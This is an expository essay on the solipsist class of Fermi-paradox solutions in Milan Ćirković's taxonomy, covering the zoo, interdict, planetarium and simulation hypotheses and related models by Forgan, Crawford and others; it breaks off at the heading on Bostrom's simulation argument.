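# Solipsist Solutions to the Fermi Paradox in Ćirković's Taxonomy

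## The paradox, its hidden assumptions and the solipsist class

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that technological civilisations are common and old and the lack of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues "Where is everybody?" over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in the summer of 1950, in a conversation that had begun with flying saucers. Scientists, philosophers and novelists have since offered dozens of answers. In *The Great Silence* (2018), the astronomer Milan Ćirković discusses 36 of them and sorts them by the assumption each gives up. He calls thirteen of them solipsist. According to these, extraterrestrials only appear to be absent, either because they hide or because our observations don't show what is really there.

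### The paradox and its timescales

In *Velika tišina*, the Serbian edition of the book, Ćirković (2020) reconstructs Fermi's reasoning from the size and age of the Milky Way. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a species travelling at one hundredth of the speed of light could cross it in about ten million years. The galaxy is around a thousand times older than that. If one species tried to spread and failed, another had time to succeed, so somebody should have arrived by now.

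Ćirković (2009), in the review article *Fermi's Paradox*, puts the time needed to colonise the galaxy at 10⁶ to 10⁸ years. He names it the Fermi-Hart timescale, after Fermi and Michael Hart, who developed the argument in 1975. The lower figure assumes self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves from local material wherever they land, so their number grows exponentially. The argument holds without such probes, because Earth is about 4.46 billion years old, long enough for more than forty successive colonisations at 10⁸ years each.

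The ages of other planets make the mismatch worse. Charles Lineweaver calculated in 2001 that Earth-like planets began to form more than nine billion years ago and have a median age of about 6.4 billion years. The typical one is therefore about 1.9 billion years older than Earth, give or take 0.7 billion, a difference of between 19 and 1,900 Fermi-Hart times. Inferring old civilisations from old planets, however, assumes that life elsewhere develops at roughly Earth's pace.

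Ćirković distinguishes three versions of the paradox, in increasing strength. The proto version concerns only the absence of visitors on Earth. The weak version extends this to the absence of visitors or their artefacts anywhere in the Solar System. The strong version starts from the Great Silence, the observation that we have found no trace of extraterrestrial technology anywhere in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now.

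The weak version is easily resolved if interstellar travel is impossible, because then nobody could come here. This doesn't resolve the strong version, because a civilisation that never left home could still be visible from Earth. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet (type I), a star (type II) or a galaxy (type III). A type III civilisation ought to be conspicuous even from another galaxy, but Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, points out that astronomers have surveyed a huge volume of space without finding one.

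Some critics deny that there is a paradox to explain. In the review *Milan M. Ćirković: The Great Silence*, the astronomer Jason Wright (2018) objects that the book assumes that at least some ancient species would have nearly reached the top of Kardashev's scale, and that a galaxy full of their technology would have been hard to miss. Wright thinks we have barely begun to search. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) instead challenges the expectation that other civilizations exist in the Milky Way. When the calculation includes the full scientific uncertainty in its inputs, it is not unlikely that we are alone in the galaxy. If either objection holds, we do not need hidden extraterrestrials to explain the silence.

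### Five assumptions and four classes

The timescales and the silence form a paradox only under further assumptions. Ćirković's 2009 article gives five, which most discussions leave unstated.

Realism, which he then called "naive realism", is the assumption that there is a material world out there and that we usually perceive it correctly. For the paradox, this means that if astronomers see no extraterrestrials, there are none in view. Naturalism rules out supernatural agents as an explanation. Copernicanism is the assumption that the Earth and its observers are not special, which justifies inferring old civilisations from old planets. Gradualism, which comes from Charles Lyell's nineteenth-century geology, is the assumption that the processes we see today also shaped the past, without decisive catastrophes.

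The fifth assumption, non-exclusivity, is more a rule for choosing explanations than a claim about the world. It favours explanations that need few independent causes. Ćirković takes it from a 1983 review by the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin. If one civilisation destroys itself in a nuclear war, for example, that explains the silence only if all the others do the same, each for its own local reasons. Such a solution is called soft because it fails if a single civilisation behaves differently. A hard solution needs only one cause, such as a gamma-ray burst, a stellar explosion that could cause mass extinctions across a large part of the galaxy.

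Softness severely weakens a solution. If each of *N* civilisations independently falls silent with probability *p*, the chance that all of them do is *pᴺ*. When *p* is 99 percent, the chance that all fall silent is about 37 percent for a hundred civilisations and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* makes the same point, that a mechanism that removed only 99 percent of civilisations would do little to resolve the paradox.

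Giving up an assumption removes the contradiction, and Ćirković classifies solutions by the assumption they give up. Solipsist solutions reject realism, and he condenses them to "They are here". Rare-Earth solutions ("They do not exist") reject Copernicanism and hold that complex life needs a combination of conditions that almost no other planet meets. Neocatastrophic solutions reject gradualism and hold that some disaster, natural or self-inflicted, has so far stopped civilisations from arriving or showing themselves. No class rejects naturalism. In the essay *Close Encounters of the Philosophical Kind* (2016), Ćirković calls supernaturalism "effectively a non-starter" for this problem.

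The 2009 scheme had only those three classes. Ćirković's book *The Great Silence* adds a fourth, the logistic class, and Broderick's review of it (2019) lists thirteen solipsist hypotheses, five rare-Earth, ten neocatastrophic and eight logistic. CERN Courier's review (2018) describes the logistic class as the most heterogeneous because it collects possible universal physical, economic or metabolic limits. One logistic hypothesis places advanced civilisations on the cold, dim rim of the galaxy, where the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is seldom directed. Ćirković and the computer scientist Robert Bradbury had made a similar argument earlier in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*. They found the rare-Earth and neocatastrophic answers unsatisfactory and proposed an economic and informational one.

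The fourth class fits the sorting rule less neatly than the others. Ćirković writes in the preface that abandoning one postulate at a time produces four families, but CERN Courier matches only three of them to assumptions from the original five. He does not claim that his scheme is the only one possible. *A non-anthropocentric solution to the Fermi paradox* (Rakić, 2024), for instance, divides the field into exceptionality, annihilation and communication-barrier solutions.

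### What "solipsist" means here

In the 2009 article, a solipsist solution rejects the premise that there are no extraterrestrial civilisations on Earth or within reach of our observations in the Solar System and the Milky Way. Such solutions usually add that extraterrestrials are, or once were, in our neighbourhood. They attribute the apparent absence of extraterrestrials to our observations and their limits.

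Like philosophical solipsism, the doctrine that only one's own mind exists, the thirteen solipsist hypotheses are based on distrust of appearances and are hard to test. Ćirković thinks that most of them are either as untestable as the metaphysical doctrine or testable only over immense stretches of space and time. None of them includes the doctrine itself, and most add minds to the universe.

Carl Sagan and William Newman had already used "solipsist" in a different sense in 1983, against the physicist Frank Tipler. Tipler had argued from the absence of self-replicating probes that humanity is alone in the galaxy. Sagan and Newman meant someone who believes that we are alone, whereas Ćirković usually means someone who believes that extraterrestrials exist but we cannot see them. In his taxonomy, Ćirković shortens Tipler's conclusion to "They do not exist".

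Seven of the thirteen hypotheses were already named in the 2009 article: UFOs, special creation, the zoo, the interdict, directed panspermia, the planetarium and the simulation. The article also mentioned a "leaky" interdict in passing. The table lists all thirteen hypotheses from the book and what we are wrong about if each is true.

| Hypothesis | What it claims | What we have wrong |
|---|---|---|
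| Fermi's Flying Saucers | Extraterrestrials are on Earth now, and some UFO reports are of them | Which sightings to believe |
| Ancient Flying Saucers | They visited Earth in the distant past | Earth's history |
| Special Creation | Humanity has a supernatural origin, so there is no reason to expect others | The origin of humanity |
| Zoo | Advanced civilisations have set our region aside and leave it alone | Who lives among the stars |
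| Interdict | Advanced civilisations forbid contact with planets such as Earth | Who lives among the stars |
| Leaky Interdict | The ban exists, with rare and sporadic breaches | Who lives among the stars |
| Planetarium | An advanced civilisation shows us an artificial sky | The sky itself |
| Peer | A supercivilisation made our cosmic domain as an experiment, and its other inhabitants are too much like us to be detectable | The origin of our domain, and who else is in it |
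| Simulation | We live in a computer simulation that includes no extraterrestrials | The nature of physical reality |
| The Paranoid Style in Galactic Politics | Civilisations encrypt their signals so well that they look like background radiation | Which noise is a signal |
| Directed Panspermia | Somebody deliberately seeded Earth with microorganisms | The ancestry of life on Earth |
| Bit-String Invaders | Extraterrestrials exist or travel as compact strings of data, some of them already on Earth | What counts as a visitor |
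| New Cosmogony | Civilisations billions of years old operate through what we take for the laws of physics | The origin of those laws |

### Does one broken assumption unite the class?

Some entries in the right-hand column have little to do with realism. Special creation fits worst. If a supernatural cause produced humanity and nobody else, the sky looks empty because it is empty, and our observations are correct. This view rejects naturalism instead. Ćirković includes it only to the extent that it can be formulated as a hypothesis, and he concedes in a note that its method resembles that of the rare-Earth answers. His main example is Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection, who argued in 1903 that a "cosmic mind" had a key role in the scheme of things. Special creation's place among the solipsist solutions seems to be a matter of convenience, since a separate class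 for answers without naturalism would have contained only this entry, which Ćirković regards as useless to science.

Directed panspermia also doesn't require anyone to be hiding. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel proposed it in 1973, partly tongue in cheek and partly to expose weaknesses in the theories of the origin of life current at the time. Under their hypothesis, all life on Earth, including us, is the trace of extraterrestrial activity that everyone has failed to find. This contradicts the premise that nobody has ever been here, so the hypothesis technically meets the definition of a solipsist solution. It answers the proto version of the paradox but does little to resolve the strong version. Ćirković asks why we see no other sign of the parent civilisation, which must by now be immensely old. If it died out, the other planets it seeded still need explaining, because evolution should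 have run faster on some of them than on Earth, yet we see no sign of their inhabitants.

Ćirković does find one puzzle that directed panspermia might help explain. The physicist Ken Olum asked in 2004 why we find ourselves in a small civilisation. Ours has about 10¹⁰ members, and one that filled a galaxy might have 10¹⁹. Even if 99 percent of civilisations are small, almost all observers live in the large ones. Ćirković puts the chance of our being in a small one at about 10⁻⁸, though these figures make it nearer 10⁻⁷. One of Olum's possible explanations is that we belong to a large civilisation without knowing it, which could be literally true if somebody planted life here. Ćirković thinks Olum's argument has systematic faults, so this is more a curiosity than evidence. He also sees no way to test whether the seeding was intentional, but he thinks directed panspermia would become much more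 plausible if our own spacecraft accidentally seeded another body in the Solar System.

The zoo hypothesis, the best-known member of the class, is a harder case. It is consistent with all of astronomers' measurements, and only the inference from "we detect nobody" to "nobody is there" fails. One can drop that inference and remain a realist in any ordinary sense. Yet in *Close Encounters of the Philosophical Kind* Ćirković says that non-realism requires rejecting a large body of data gathered over decades or even centuries of observational astronomy. The planetarium hypothesis does require this, since its sky is fake, and so in its own way does the simulation hypothesis. The zoo hypothesis requires rejecting far less. In the New Cosmogony, which Ćirković borrows from the novelist Stanisław Lem, physicists even measure the laws of nature correctly and are mistaken only about their origin.

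A definition loose enough to cover all of these would include too much. If a solution only had to blame the apparent absence on the limits of our observations, the class would include Wright's own suggestion that the galaxy is not silent and we are just not listening, as well as the logistic hypothesis about civilisations on the galactic rim. Neither belongs with the planetarium, apparently because better telescopes pointed in the right direction would settle them. Such telescopes might not help if a civilisation controls what reaches them, or if we live in a simulation that contains nobody to find. Resistance to further observation therefore describes the core of the class better than the loss of realism does, though directed panspermia and special creation fall outside that core.

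The members of the class also differ in hardness. According to Ćirković, the zoo, interdict and planetarium hypotheses are soft because they all presume large-scale cultural uniformity. The simulation hypothesis does not presume this, because whoever designs a simulation decides what it contains.

### Ćirković's verdict and his grades

In 2009, Ćirković called the solipsist hypotheses "a council of despair" and said he mentioned them mostly for logical completeness. Some of the ideas have long belonged to what he calls the lunatic fringe, but he argues that ignoring them for that reason would give the quacks too much power.

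Apart from testability, Ćirković's main argument against solipsist solutions is that they reject realism when rejecting a narrower assumption would be enough. Realism underlies practically all of science. Copernicanism and gradualism are narrower lessons from the history of particular sciences, and he regards gradualism as already discredited in the study of the Earth and planets. Defenders can reply that the paradox is unusual enough to justify unusual measures, but Ćirković answers that this is hard to maintain while a less drastic solution is available.

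The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it is hard to square with Ćirković's own ranking. He lists the hypotheses in rough order from less to more viable, starting with UFOs and special creation, then the zoo and interdict, directed panspermia, the planetarium and finally the simulation. The last two, which he ranks as most viable, discard the most data. He has a defence for the simulation, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for it in 2003 on grounds unrelated to the Fermi paradox. Ćirković allows that it might be quite probable, given further assumptions about growing computing power and the falling cost of processing information. He offers no comparable independent case for the planetarium, which by his own account is also soft.

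Ćirković also credits solipsist solutions with one real advantage, which is that they don't have to address how probable the origin of life or of intelligence is, as every rival must. In 2009 he knew of no clearly hard solution among the rivals that met all his methodological requirements. He favored the neocatastrophic hypotheses, which he thought gave the best grounds for guarded optimism about SETI, and he admits in the preface to the book that he leans towards SETI. A reader who does not share that leaning might judge differently how serious it is to give up each assumption, particularly Copernicanism.

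In a chapter of the book with "tournament" in its title, Ćirković grades each of the 36 hypotheses from A to F. Broderick finds the marks rather subjective and counts nine Fs. The highest grade, an A-minus, goes only to the Gaian Window, a rare-Earth answer on which few Earth-like planets ever develop a stable feedback between life and environment. Every solipsist hypothesis scored lower. CERN Courier explains that the grades rate how fully each hypothesis would solve the paradox, not how probable it is. For example, Crick and Orgel could be right about where life on Earth came from, but the silence would still be almost as puzzling.

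## Hidden extraterrestrials: the zoo and interdict hypotheses

In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the radio astronomer John Ball suggested that extraterrestrial intelligence may be almost everywhere and has set us aside in a wilderness area or zoo. The wilderness area is the better comparison, since zoo animals can see their keepers. Ball predicted that we would never find these civilisations "because they do not want to be found", and assumed that they have the technology to ensure this (both quoted in Nielsen's 2015 paper *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*). He called the hypothesis "falsifiable, but not, in principle, confirmable by future observations" (quoted in Universe Today), because one undisputed signal would refute it but continued silence could not prove it.

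### Who hides, and from whom

In Ball's zoo hypothesis, the extraterrestrial keepers hide from us partly for our benefit. Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, borrowed this motive from Thomas Kuiper and Mark Morris, who had argued in 1977 that full contact with a superior civilisation would abort our further development. Such a civilisation could teach us everything we might otherwise have discovered, and Ball did not want to be a perpetual pupil. His keepers watch but do not interfere. If they did, he thought, we could no longer trust our own experiments, and the hypothesis would fall outside science. They must still keep everyone else out of the reserve, or at least out of our sight.

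Martyn Fogg's interdict hypothesis of 1987 proposes that advanced civilisations forbid one another to contact planets like Earth or to show themselves there. Lane (2025) explains in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis* that Fogg's civilisations value information above everything else. Earth produces biological and cultural information that exists nowhere else, and contact would spoil it by making us more like our visitors. The ban must bind every civilisation that could reach us, including any that cares little for information. The zoo and interdict hypotheses overlap so much that later authors often treat them as one.

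James Deardorff's leaky interdict (1986) allows rare breaches of the ban, which would account for some UFO reports. The motives can be ethical, prudent or practical, as in the other versions, but enforcement is stranger because somebody has to keep the breaches too few and ambiguous to convince us. In his 2009 article, Ćirković calls the attempt to link the interdict with UFOs clearly problematic.

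In "The Paranoid Style in Galactic Politics", civilisations hide from one another out of fear, and we are among those who fail to notice them. They need no agreement to leave Earth alone, because each encrypts its messages for its own protection, making them look like background radiation. Edward Snowden, who leaked secret files of the US National Security Agency in 2013, suggested something similar in 2015, although in his version encryption is the default for any advanced society. The Intercept's *How Scientists Search the Cosmos for Alien Signals* (2015) gives the main objection. Encryption makes a message look like noise, but it does not hide the fact that somebody is transmitting. A transmitter's signal comes from one place in the sky, often on a narrow band of frequencies, whereas the cosmic background comes almost evenly from all directions. Hiding would explain the silence only if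 every civilisation disguised its transmissions as well as their content.

Fear can also produce silence even if not every civilisation chooses it. In the "dark forest" of the novelist Liu Cixin, each civilisation is a potential threat to every other, and the safest policy is to strike first. Lane points out that a single silent hunter would be enough, because civilisations that understood the danger would hide and the hunter would soon destroy the rest. Lane also sees a weakness in this explanation, since an ancient hunter interested only in its own safety could have destroyed life on Earth long before we built radios, yet life here has survived.

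### The premises of the zoo argument

For a zoo or an interdict to explain the silence, five things must be true:

1. Other technological civilisations exist.
2. They can reach or observe us.
3. They want to stay hidden from us.
4. They are able to stay hidden.
5. None of them breaks ranks.

Anyone who finds the silence puzzling has more or less accepted that extraterrestrials exist and can get here. Ball adds that the Sun and the Earth are conspicuous, and that we would catalogue the galaxy's living planets ourselves if we could. We can easily imagine a single civilisation wanting to hide. But if there are many, one message or spacecraft from any of them would end the secrecy, which makes the zoo hypothesis a soft solution.

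A reader of Centauri Dreams, a blog on interstellar flight, made a rough estimate of how often settlers would have to uphold the taboo. If they have occupied 20 stars near the Sun for 100 million years, and each settlement reconsiders its customs once a century, they must uphold it in 20 million separate decisions. The taboo must also protect any planet where intelligence might one day evolve, rather than only forbid talking to humans, who did not exist for most of that time.

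Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, replies that the decisions would not be independent if the first successful civilisation influenced all the others. He drew the times at which civilisations arise from a bell curve and measured the gaps between them. Even in a crowded galaxy, the first few gaps can be as long as geological epochs. In his simulations, the first civilisation could be alone for up to 300 million years, long enough to reach the home of the second before anyone evolved there. It could then forbid colonisation and interference, and its successors could pass the rule on after it had died out.

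### Forgan's broken chain

Hair considered when civilisations arise but not where. The astronomer Duncan Forgan objected that a long head start is useless to a civilisation too far away to make use of it. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, combined time and distance in one quantity:

H = c²(IAT)² − |Δr|²

Here c is the speed of light, IAT is the inter-arrival time between two successive civilisations, and |Δr| is the distance between them. A civilisation "arrives" when it can first receive interstellar messages. If H is positive, a signal from the older civilisation can reach the younger one before that moment. If H is negative, the younger civilisation arrives before any signal from the older one can reach it, and may already have formed its own views about contact.

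If two civilisations are 50,000 light years apart and the second arises 30,000 years after the first, light from the first has covered only 30,000 light years by then. H is 30,000² − 50,000², or −1.6 billion square light years, so the link fails. If the time gap is 60,000 years instead, H is +1.1 billion, and the first civilisation's signal arrives 10,000 years before the second can receive it.

Forgan first applied this test to five toy models and ran each 10,000 times. The models contained 100, 1,000 or 10,000 civilisations, placed at random in a thin ring between 7 and 9 kiloparsecs from the galactic centre (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). Arrival times followed bell curves with standard deviations of 650 million to 1.5 billion years. The first civilisation was sometimes alone in the galaxy for as long as two billion years, but Forgan reports that H then changed sign repeatedly,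 so the chain of influence kept breaking.

He then used 30 simulated galaxies with realistic populations of stars and planets. In the version where complex life is rare, gaps between arrivals reached about 300 million years, yet each of the 30 chains had at least one broken link. In a more crowded version, most gaps were shorter and H was even more negative. Spacecraft would do worse than signals because they are slower than light.

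Some of these numbers are inconsistent. Forgan reports an H of about 2,000 for early civilisations in the sparse galaxies and converts this into a head start of about 50 million years. In his units, 2,000 is the square of about 45 kiloparsecs, which light crosses in 146,000 years. The toy models have a similar problem. At the peak arrival rate, 10,000 civilisations with a spread of 1.5 billion years appear about 380,000 years apart on average, while light crosses the ring in less than 60,000 years, so most newcomers should have heard from their predecessor. Several hundred of the 10,000 links would still fail, which is enough to break the chain. But with 100 civilisations, the gaps are so long that the chain should usually hold.

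Moreover, a broken link shows only that a newcomer has not heard from the civilisation immediately before it. The newcomer might still have heard from an older one that was closer. Forgan recognises that a very long-lived first civilisation could bridge the gaps, but he counts the need for one as a further weakness of the hypothesis.

### One club or many cliques

Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, asked how many separate groups civilisations would form. He scattered civilisations between 6 and 10 kiloparsecs from the galactic centre and gave each an arrival time and a lifetime. The earliest to arrive led the first group. Each later civilisation joined if a signal from the leader could have reached it before it emerged, and if both lived long enough to communicate. The earliest of those left over led the next group, and so on until every civilisation belonged to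 one. Forgan repeated this 30 times for each choice of settings. A single group would be a "Galactic Club" that could agree on a policy towards Earth, while more than one would be "Galactic Cliques".

The number of groups depended strongly on how close together the civilisations' arrival times were. With an average lifetime of 100,000 years and a standard deviation in arrival time of one million years, the number fell to about three once there were more than 1,000 civilisations. When the standard deviation was 100 million years, every civilisation remained its own group until the population passed 300.

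Forgan gives three different thresholds for how long civilisations must last:

- In the runs with 500 civilisations, a single club required an average lifetime above about 250,000 years, counted from the point at which a civilisation can communicate.
- In the conclusion, typical lifetimes below one million years probably lead to many cliques. A club is possible if all civilisations last much longer than that and also arrive quite close together.
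- In the abstract, the average lifetime must be several million years, the number of civilisations relatively large, and the time between arrivals a few million years or less.

The first figure comes from one set of runs and the other two are general summaries, so none is a precise limit. All three suggest that a club needs long-lived civilisations that arise close together in time, which is nearly the opposite of Hair's long head start. Forgan doubts that civilisations would arise so close together. Even gamma-ray bursts, which might reset evolution on many planets at once, sterilise a region only a few kiloparsecs across, which is smaller than the galactic habitable zone.

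However, the grouping rule can split what Hair would count as one tradition. If the first civilisation teaches a second and dies out, and the second then teaches a third, Forgan's algorithm puts the third in a new group because it never communicated with the original leader. Neither of Forgan's models fully tests a rule that can spread by any available route.

Neither model rules out a policy imposed later by force. Both concern what civilisations know when they emerge, and cliques that start out with different customs may meet afterwards, when one might conquer the rest or pressure them into obedience. Forgan concludes that if the zoo hypothesis is correct and depends on a single galactic culture, somebody most likely imposed that culture by political or military means, perhaps against the wishes of others. Many civilisations would then not need to reach the same view by coincidence, but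 the victor would still have to police the galaxy and avoid changing its mind.

Perhaps only the civilisation whose territory includes Earth needs a policy of avoiding contact, and the customs of the others don't matter much. Another reader of Centauri Dreams compared this to the Monroe Doctrine, under which the United States warned European powers to stay out of the Americas. The idea is an appealing explanation for why nobody has landed here, but it does less to resolve the strong version of the paradox, because the local civilisation would also have to block or disguise the signs of distant civilisations that are not hiding. Stars also orbit the galactic centre at different rates, so over billions of years the Sun would pass from one civilisation's territory to another's.

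### The zoo hypothesis or nothing

Despite these problems, some astronomers consider the zoo hypothesis the best explanation that includes many civilisations. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2023) reviewed the proposed solutions and concluded that either technological civilisations are extremely rare or absent in the galaxy, or they are deliberately hiding. They call this choice "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", and they think humanity may be able to settle it within half a century if exploration continues.

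Crawford (2026) explains in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* why he finds the choice so stark. Under the most optimistic assumptions, one new civilisation appears in the galaxy every year. If each lasts 1,000 years, only about 1,000 exist now, and the nearest is probably thousands of light years away, so it is not very surprising that we have not heard from any. But about ten billion would have existed over the galaxy's history, and it is much harder to explain why none of them ever took over the Earth, where life has evolved for billions of years without obvious interference.

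Crawford does not think the zoo hypothesis can explain why we see no sign of other civilisations if the galaxy has many of them. He sees no reason why they would all obey the same rules, and he calls the assumption that they would a "monocultural fallacy", a term he takes from Wright and colleagues. He concludes instead that optimistic estimates of the number of civilisations are probably wrong, most likely because one or more of the biological steps towards technology is very improbable.

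The physicist Amri Wandel has proposed that if extraterrestrials care only about technological societies, they need to have hidden from us for a few thousand years at most, or perhaps a few hundred. Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) describes Crawford and Schulze-Makuch as unenthusiastic about the idea. It leaves less time for somebody to give the secret away, but it doesn't solve Crawford's puzzle of why nobody settled the Earth before humans became interesting, if nobody was protecting it then.

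### Could the keepers hide?

The science fiction writer Cambias argues in the blog post *The Zoo Hypothesis: Objections* that the keepers could not stay hidden. To surround our region, they must send ships from their home system past us to the far side. Light from that system travels faster than the ships and only has to reach us, so by the time the keepers have surrounded us, we can see their home system as it was after they developed interstellar travel. Such a civilisation uses enormous amounts of energy and must get rid of the waste heat. Cambias adds that the keepers would need beacons to warn others away, and that even if they hid our own zoo's beacons from us, we should see those around other zoos.

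The argument about light is correct, but light can reach the Earth without anyone noticing or recognising it. A civilisation that uses the energy of one planet would be much easier to overlook than one that uses a whole star's, and astronomers have searched only a small part of what they could. Lane also expects advanced civilisations to be able to largely cloak their planets and probes. Cambias's objection is therefore much stronger against keepers who run the whole galaxy than against a modest civilisation nearby. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch likewise regard waste heat as difficult to hide, and they add that in a crowded galaxy somebody would also have to conceal many inhabited planets.

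Crawford's most practical proposal is to search the lunar soil for particles made by other civilisations. Any civilisation that works in space produces debris, as humanity has done in only 70 years. The pressure of starlight would push the smallest pieces, such as micron-sized specks of unusual alloys, into interstellar space, and some would drift into the Solar System. Crawford calls them Arkhipov particles, after the researcher who first proposed the idea in the 1990s. A quarantine that stopped every ship and signal might be unable to stop them. They would also accumulate over billions of years, so the search could reveal civilisations that died out long before humans built telescopes.

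Finding such particles would not confirm the zoo hypothesis, since their makers might be extinct or far away, but it would make "nothing" a much less likely answer. A thorough search that found none would limit the number of spacefaring civilisations that could ever have existed, and so the number of possible keepers. Crawford also considers another test, looking for planets with rich biospheres. If these are common but never show signs of technology, somebody might be hiding, or intelligence might rarely evolve, and we could not tell which from that observation alone.

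### Are they already here?

If extraterrestrials are on Earth now, they have partly failed to hide. Lane argues, without claiming to have proved it, that their presence is a rational hypothesis that academics should stop treating as taboo. To count a hypothesis as rational, he requires only that it contradict no well-established facts, not be highly improbable for other reasons, and have some uncontradicted evidence in its favour.

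Lane's visitors want to protect themselves and gather information, and both aims give them reasons to spy on us secretly. They send self-replicating probes, which could spread from the centre of the galaxy to its edge in about five million years at one hundredth of the speed of light. This scenario doesn't need a treaty, because other civilisations would be hiding too, or already destroyed. One objection is that such advanced spies would never let us see them. Lane replies that all spies make mistakes and that some sightings may be deliberate.

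Investigators have found more or less plausible ordinary explanations for perhaps 95 percent of reports of unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the official term for UFOs. Lane argues that we can infer little from this about the remaining reports, because the reports have no common cause. His main example is an encounter during a US Navy exercise in the Pacific in November 2004. Radar operators reported objects that dropped from 28,000 feet to sea level in 0.78 seconds. Four Navy flyers saw a smooth, white, wingless object 40 to 50 feet long, which shot away as one of their planes approached. Another crew later filmed an object in infrared. Lane considers extraterrestrial activity the best explanation.

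Crawford, who discusses UAP in general rather than this case, gives three reasons to doubt that extraterrestrials cause them. UAP, whatever they are, have no logical connection to extraterrestrials. There is no persuasive evidence that extraterrestrials cause them. And if extraterrestrials did, the galaxy would have to be full of technological civilisations, for which we have no other evidence.

Lane answers the last of these well, since self-replicating probes from a single civilisation could reach every star. His answer to the other two is weaker. He admits that nobody can recognise an alien craft directly, so he has to argue by eliminating the alternatives, which works only if the reports are accurate and the list of alternatives is complete. The Navy has released none of the radar data from 2004 and only part of the video. Lane also calculates that an event that initially has a 99 percent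 chance of being secret human technology has a 67 percent chance of being extraterrestrial if no such technology has come to light 20 years later. The calculation assumes that these are the only two possible explanations and that every secret technology becomes public within 30 years. If instrument errors, mistaken witnesses or some combination of ordinary causes remain possible, the probability of an extraterrestrial origin rises much less over time. Crawford still thinks scientists should study UAP, because unexplained phenomena may teach us something new.

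## False appearances: the planetarium and simulation hypotheses

In *The Planetarium Hypothesis*, the science fiction writer Stephen Baxter (2001) suggested that we may live in an artificial universe, perhaps a kind of virtual-reality planetarium, which somebody designed to look empty. The stars we see may therefore be fake, whereas in the zoo hypothesis they are real and our telescopes only miss some of their inhabitants.

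In *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens*, the physicist Stephen Webb (2015) describes several versions. In one, the Earth and the places our spacecraft have visited are real, but everything beyond them is scenery, like the painted dome over the town in the film *The Truman Show*. In another, some of the objects around us are fake too. In the most extreme version, the builders feed an entire universe into a single mind, which comes close to philosophical solipsism.

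The builders might want to protect us, themselves or other species from the dangers of contact, which Universe Today compares to the wars and conquests that followed many first meetings between human cultures. Webb thinks it verges on paranoia to suppose that a type III civilisation, which commands the energy of a galaxy, would go to such trouble. He adds that Baxter raised the idea only as a possibility to rule out.

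The planetarium hypothesis has one advantage over the zoo hypothesis: it doesn't require distant civilisations to stay quiet, because a false sky would block their light anyway. Ćirković counts it among the hypotheses that presume cultural uniformity, but this seems too harsh, because one builder could maintain the false sky alone if it could keep everyone else from breaking in.

### The cost of a perfect fake

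Baxter asked how large a fake somebody could afford. A perfect one would pass every conceivable test, so it would have to reproduce all the information in the original. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein had shown that quantum physics limits how much information a system can hold. For a system of mass *M* (in kilograms) and radius *R* (in metres), the maximum number of bits is about:

I = 2.5 × 10⁴³ × M × R

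The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms and a radius of 6.4 × 10⁶ metres, so it could hold at most about 10⁷⁵ bits. Webb gives the limit for a hydrogen atom as about a million bits. Natural objects seem to hold much less information than these limits allow, so the builders have plenty of room to store a copy. Their main constraint is energy, and the amount they need for a fake of any given size and mass can be calculated from standard thermodynamics.

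According to Webb's account of the results, a type I civilisation, which uses the energy of one planet, could perfectly fake about 10,000 square kilometres of the Earth's surface to a height of one kilometre, which would not have been enough for ancient Sumer. A type II civilisation, with the energy of a star, could have fooled Columbus, but Captain Cook's voyages might have exposed the fake. A type III civilisation could fake a sphere with a radius of about 100 astronomical units (AU), or 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

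That is enough to contain our present civilisation, but Baxter found that no conceivable generator could perfectly contain a connected human culture about 100 light years across. One light year is about 63,000 AU, so such a culture would be far too large for a type III civilisation to fake.

### Expansion as a test

Given Baxter's limits, human expansion would test the hypothesis. The builders must ensure that our experiments always give consistent results, and the further we spread, the more they have to fake. Settlers travelling from Earth at one hundredth of the speed of light would need about 5,000 years to create a culture 100 light years across. If they found no inconsistencies, they could rule out a perfect planetarium.

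Webb thinks we have already passed the limit of what a type III civilisation could simulate perfectly. When he wrote, the Voyager 1 probe was 127 AU away and had not hit a wall, so he concludes that we do not live in a perfect simulation. His argument does not rule out an imperfect one, because Voyager sends back very little data, and the builders could fake it without reproducing every atom around the probe.

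An imperfect fake takes far fewer resources to build. For example, nobody in Sumer was likely to dig 200 metres down, so the builders could have left out everything below that depth. Webb replies that our instruments could in principle find the inconsistencies in such a fake. But we would have to look where the builders had left something out, before they could repair the fault. The test therefore works best against a perfect fake, which the builders would have little reason to choose.

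Universe Today suggests that the builders might also restrict our expansion through the physics of the simulation, such as the speed of light. But Baxter's calculation assumes that the builders obey the same physical laws as we do, and if they chose our speed of light, they may not be subject to it themselves. Webb says the argument can go no further if the builders can alter constants of nature.

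### What crosses the wall

A physical shell around the Solar System would also have to handle objects that cross it. Some comets travel thousands of AU from the Sun and come back, and astronomers have seen several objects arrive from interstellar space and leave. The builders would have to let these objects through or destroy them and make replacements. They would face the same choice with our probes, and if they destroyed Voyager, they would have to imitate its transmissions with the correct delay.

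The builders could not simply paint stars on the inside of the shell, because nearby stars shift slightly against distant ones as the Earth moves around the Sun. To reproduce this shift, the shell would have to send different light in different directions. It would also have to emit cosmic rays, some with far more energy than any human accelerator can produce. The shell's gravity would be less of a problem, because a uniform spherical shell exerts no net gravitational pull on anything inside it.

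A type III civilisation might manage all of this, but each item adds an assumption to the hypothesis, and no observation requires any of them. Webb makes the same objection using the example of a thrown ball, whose path fits both a real ball moving under gravity and a machine that imitates one. The real ball is the simpler explanation.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

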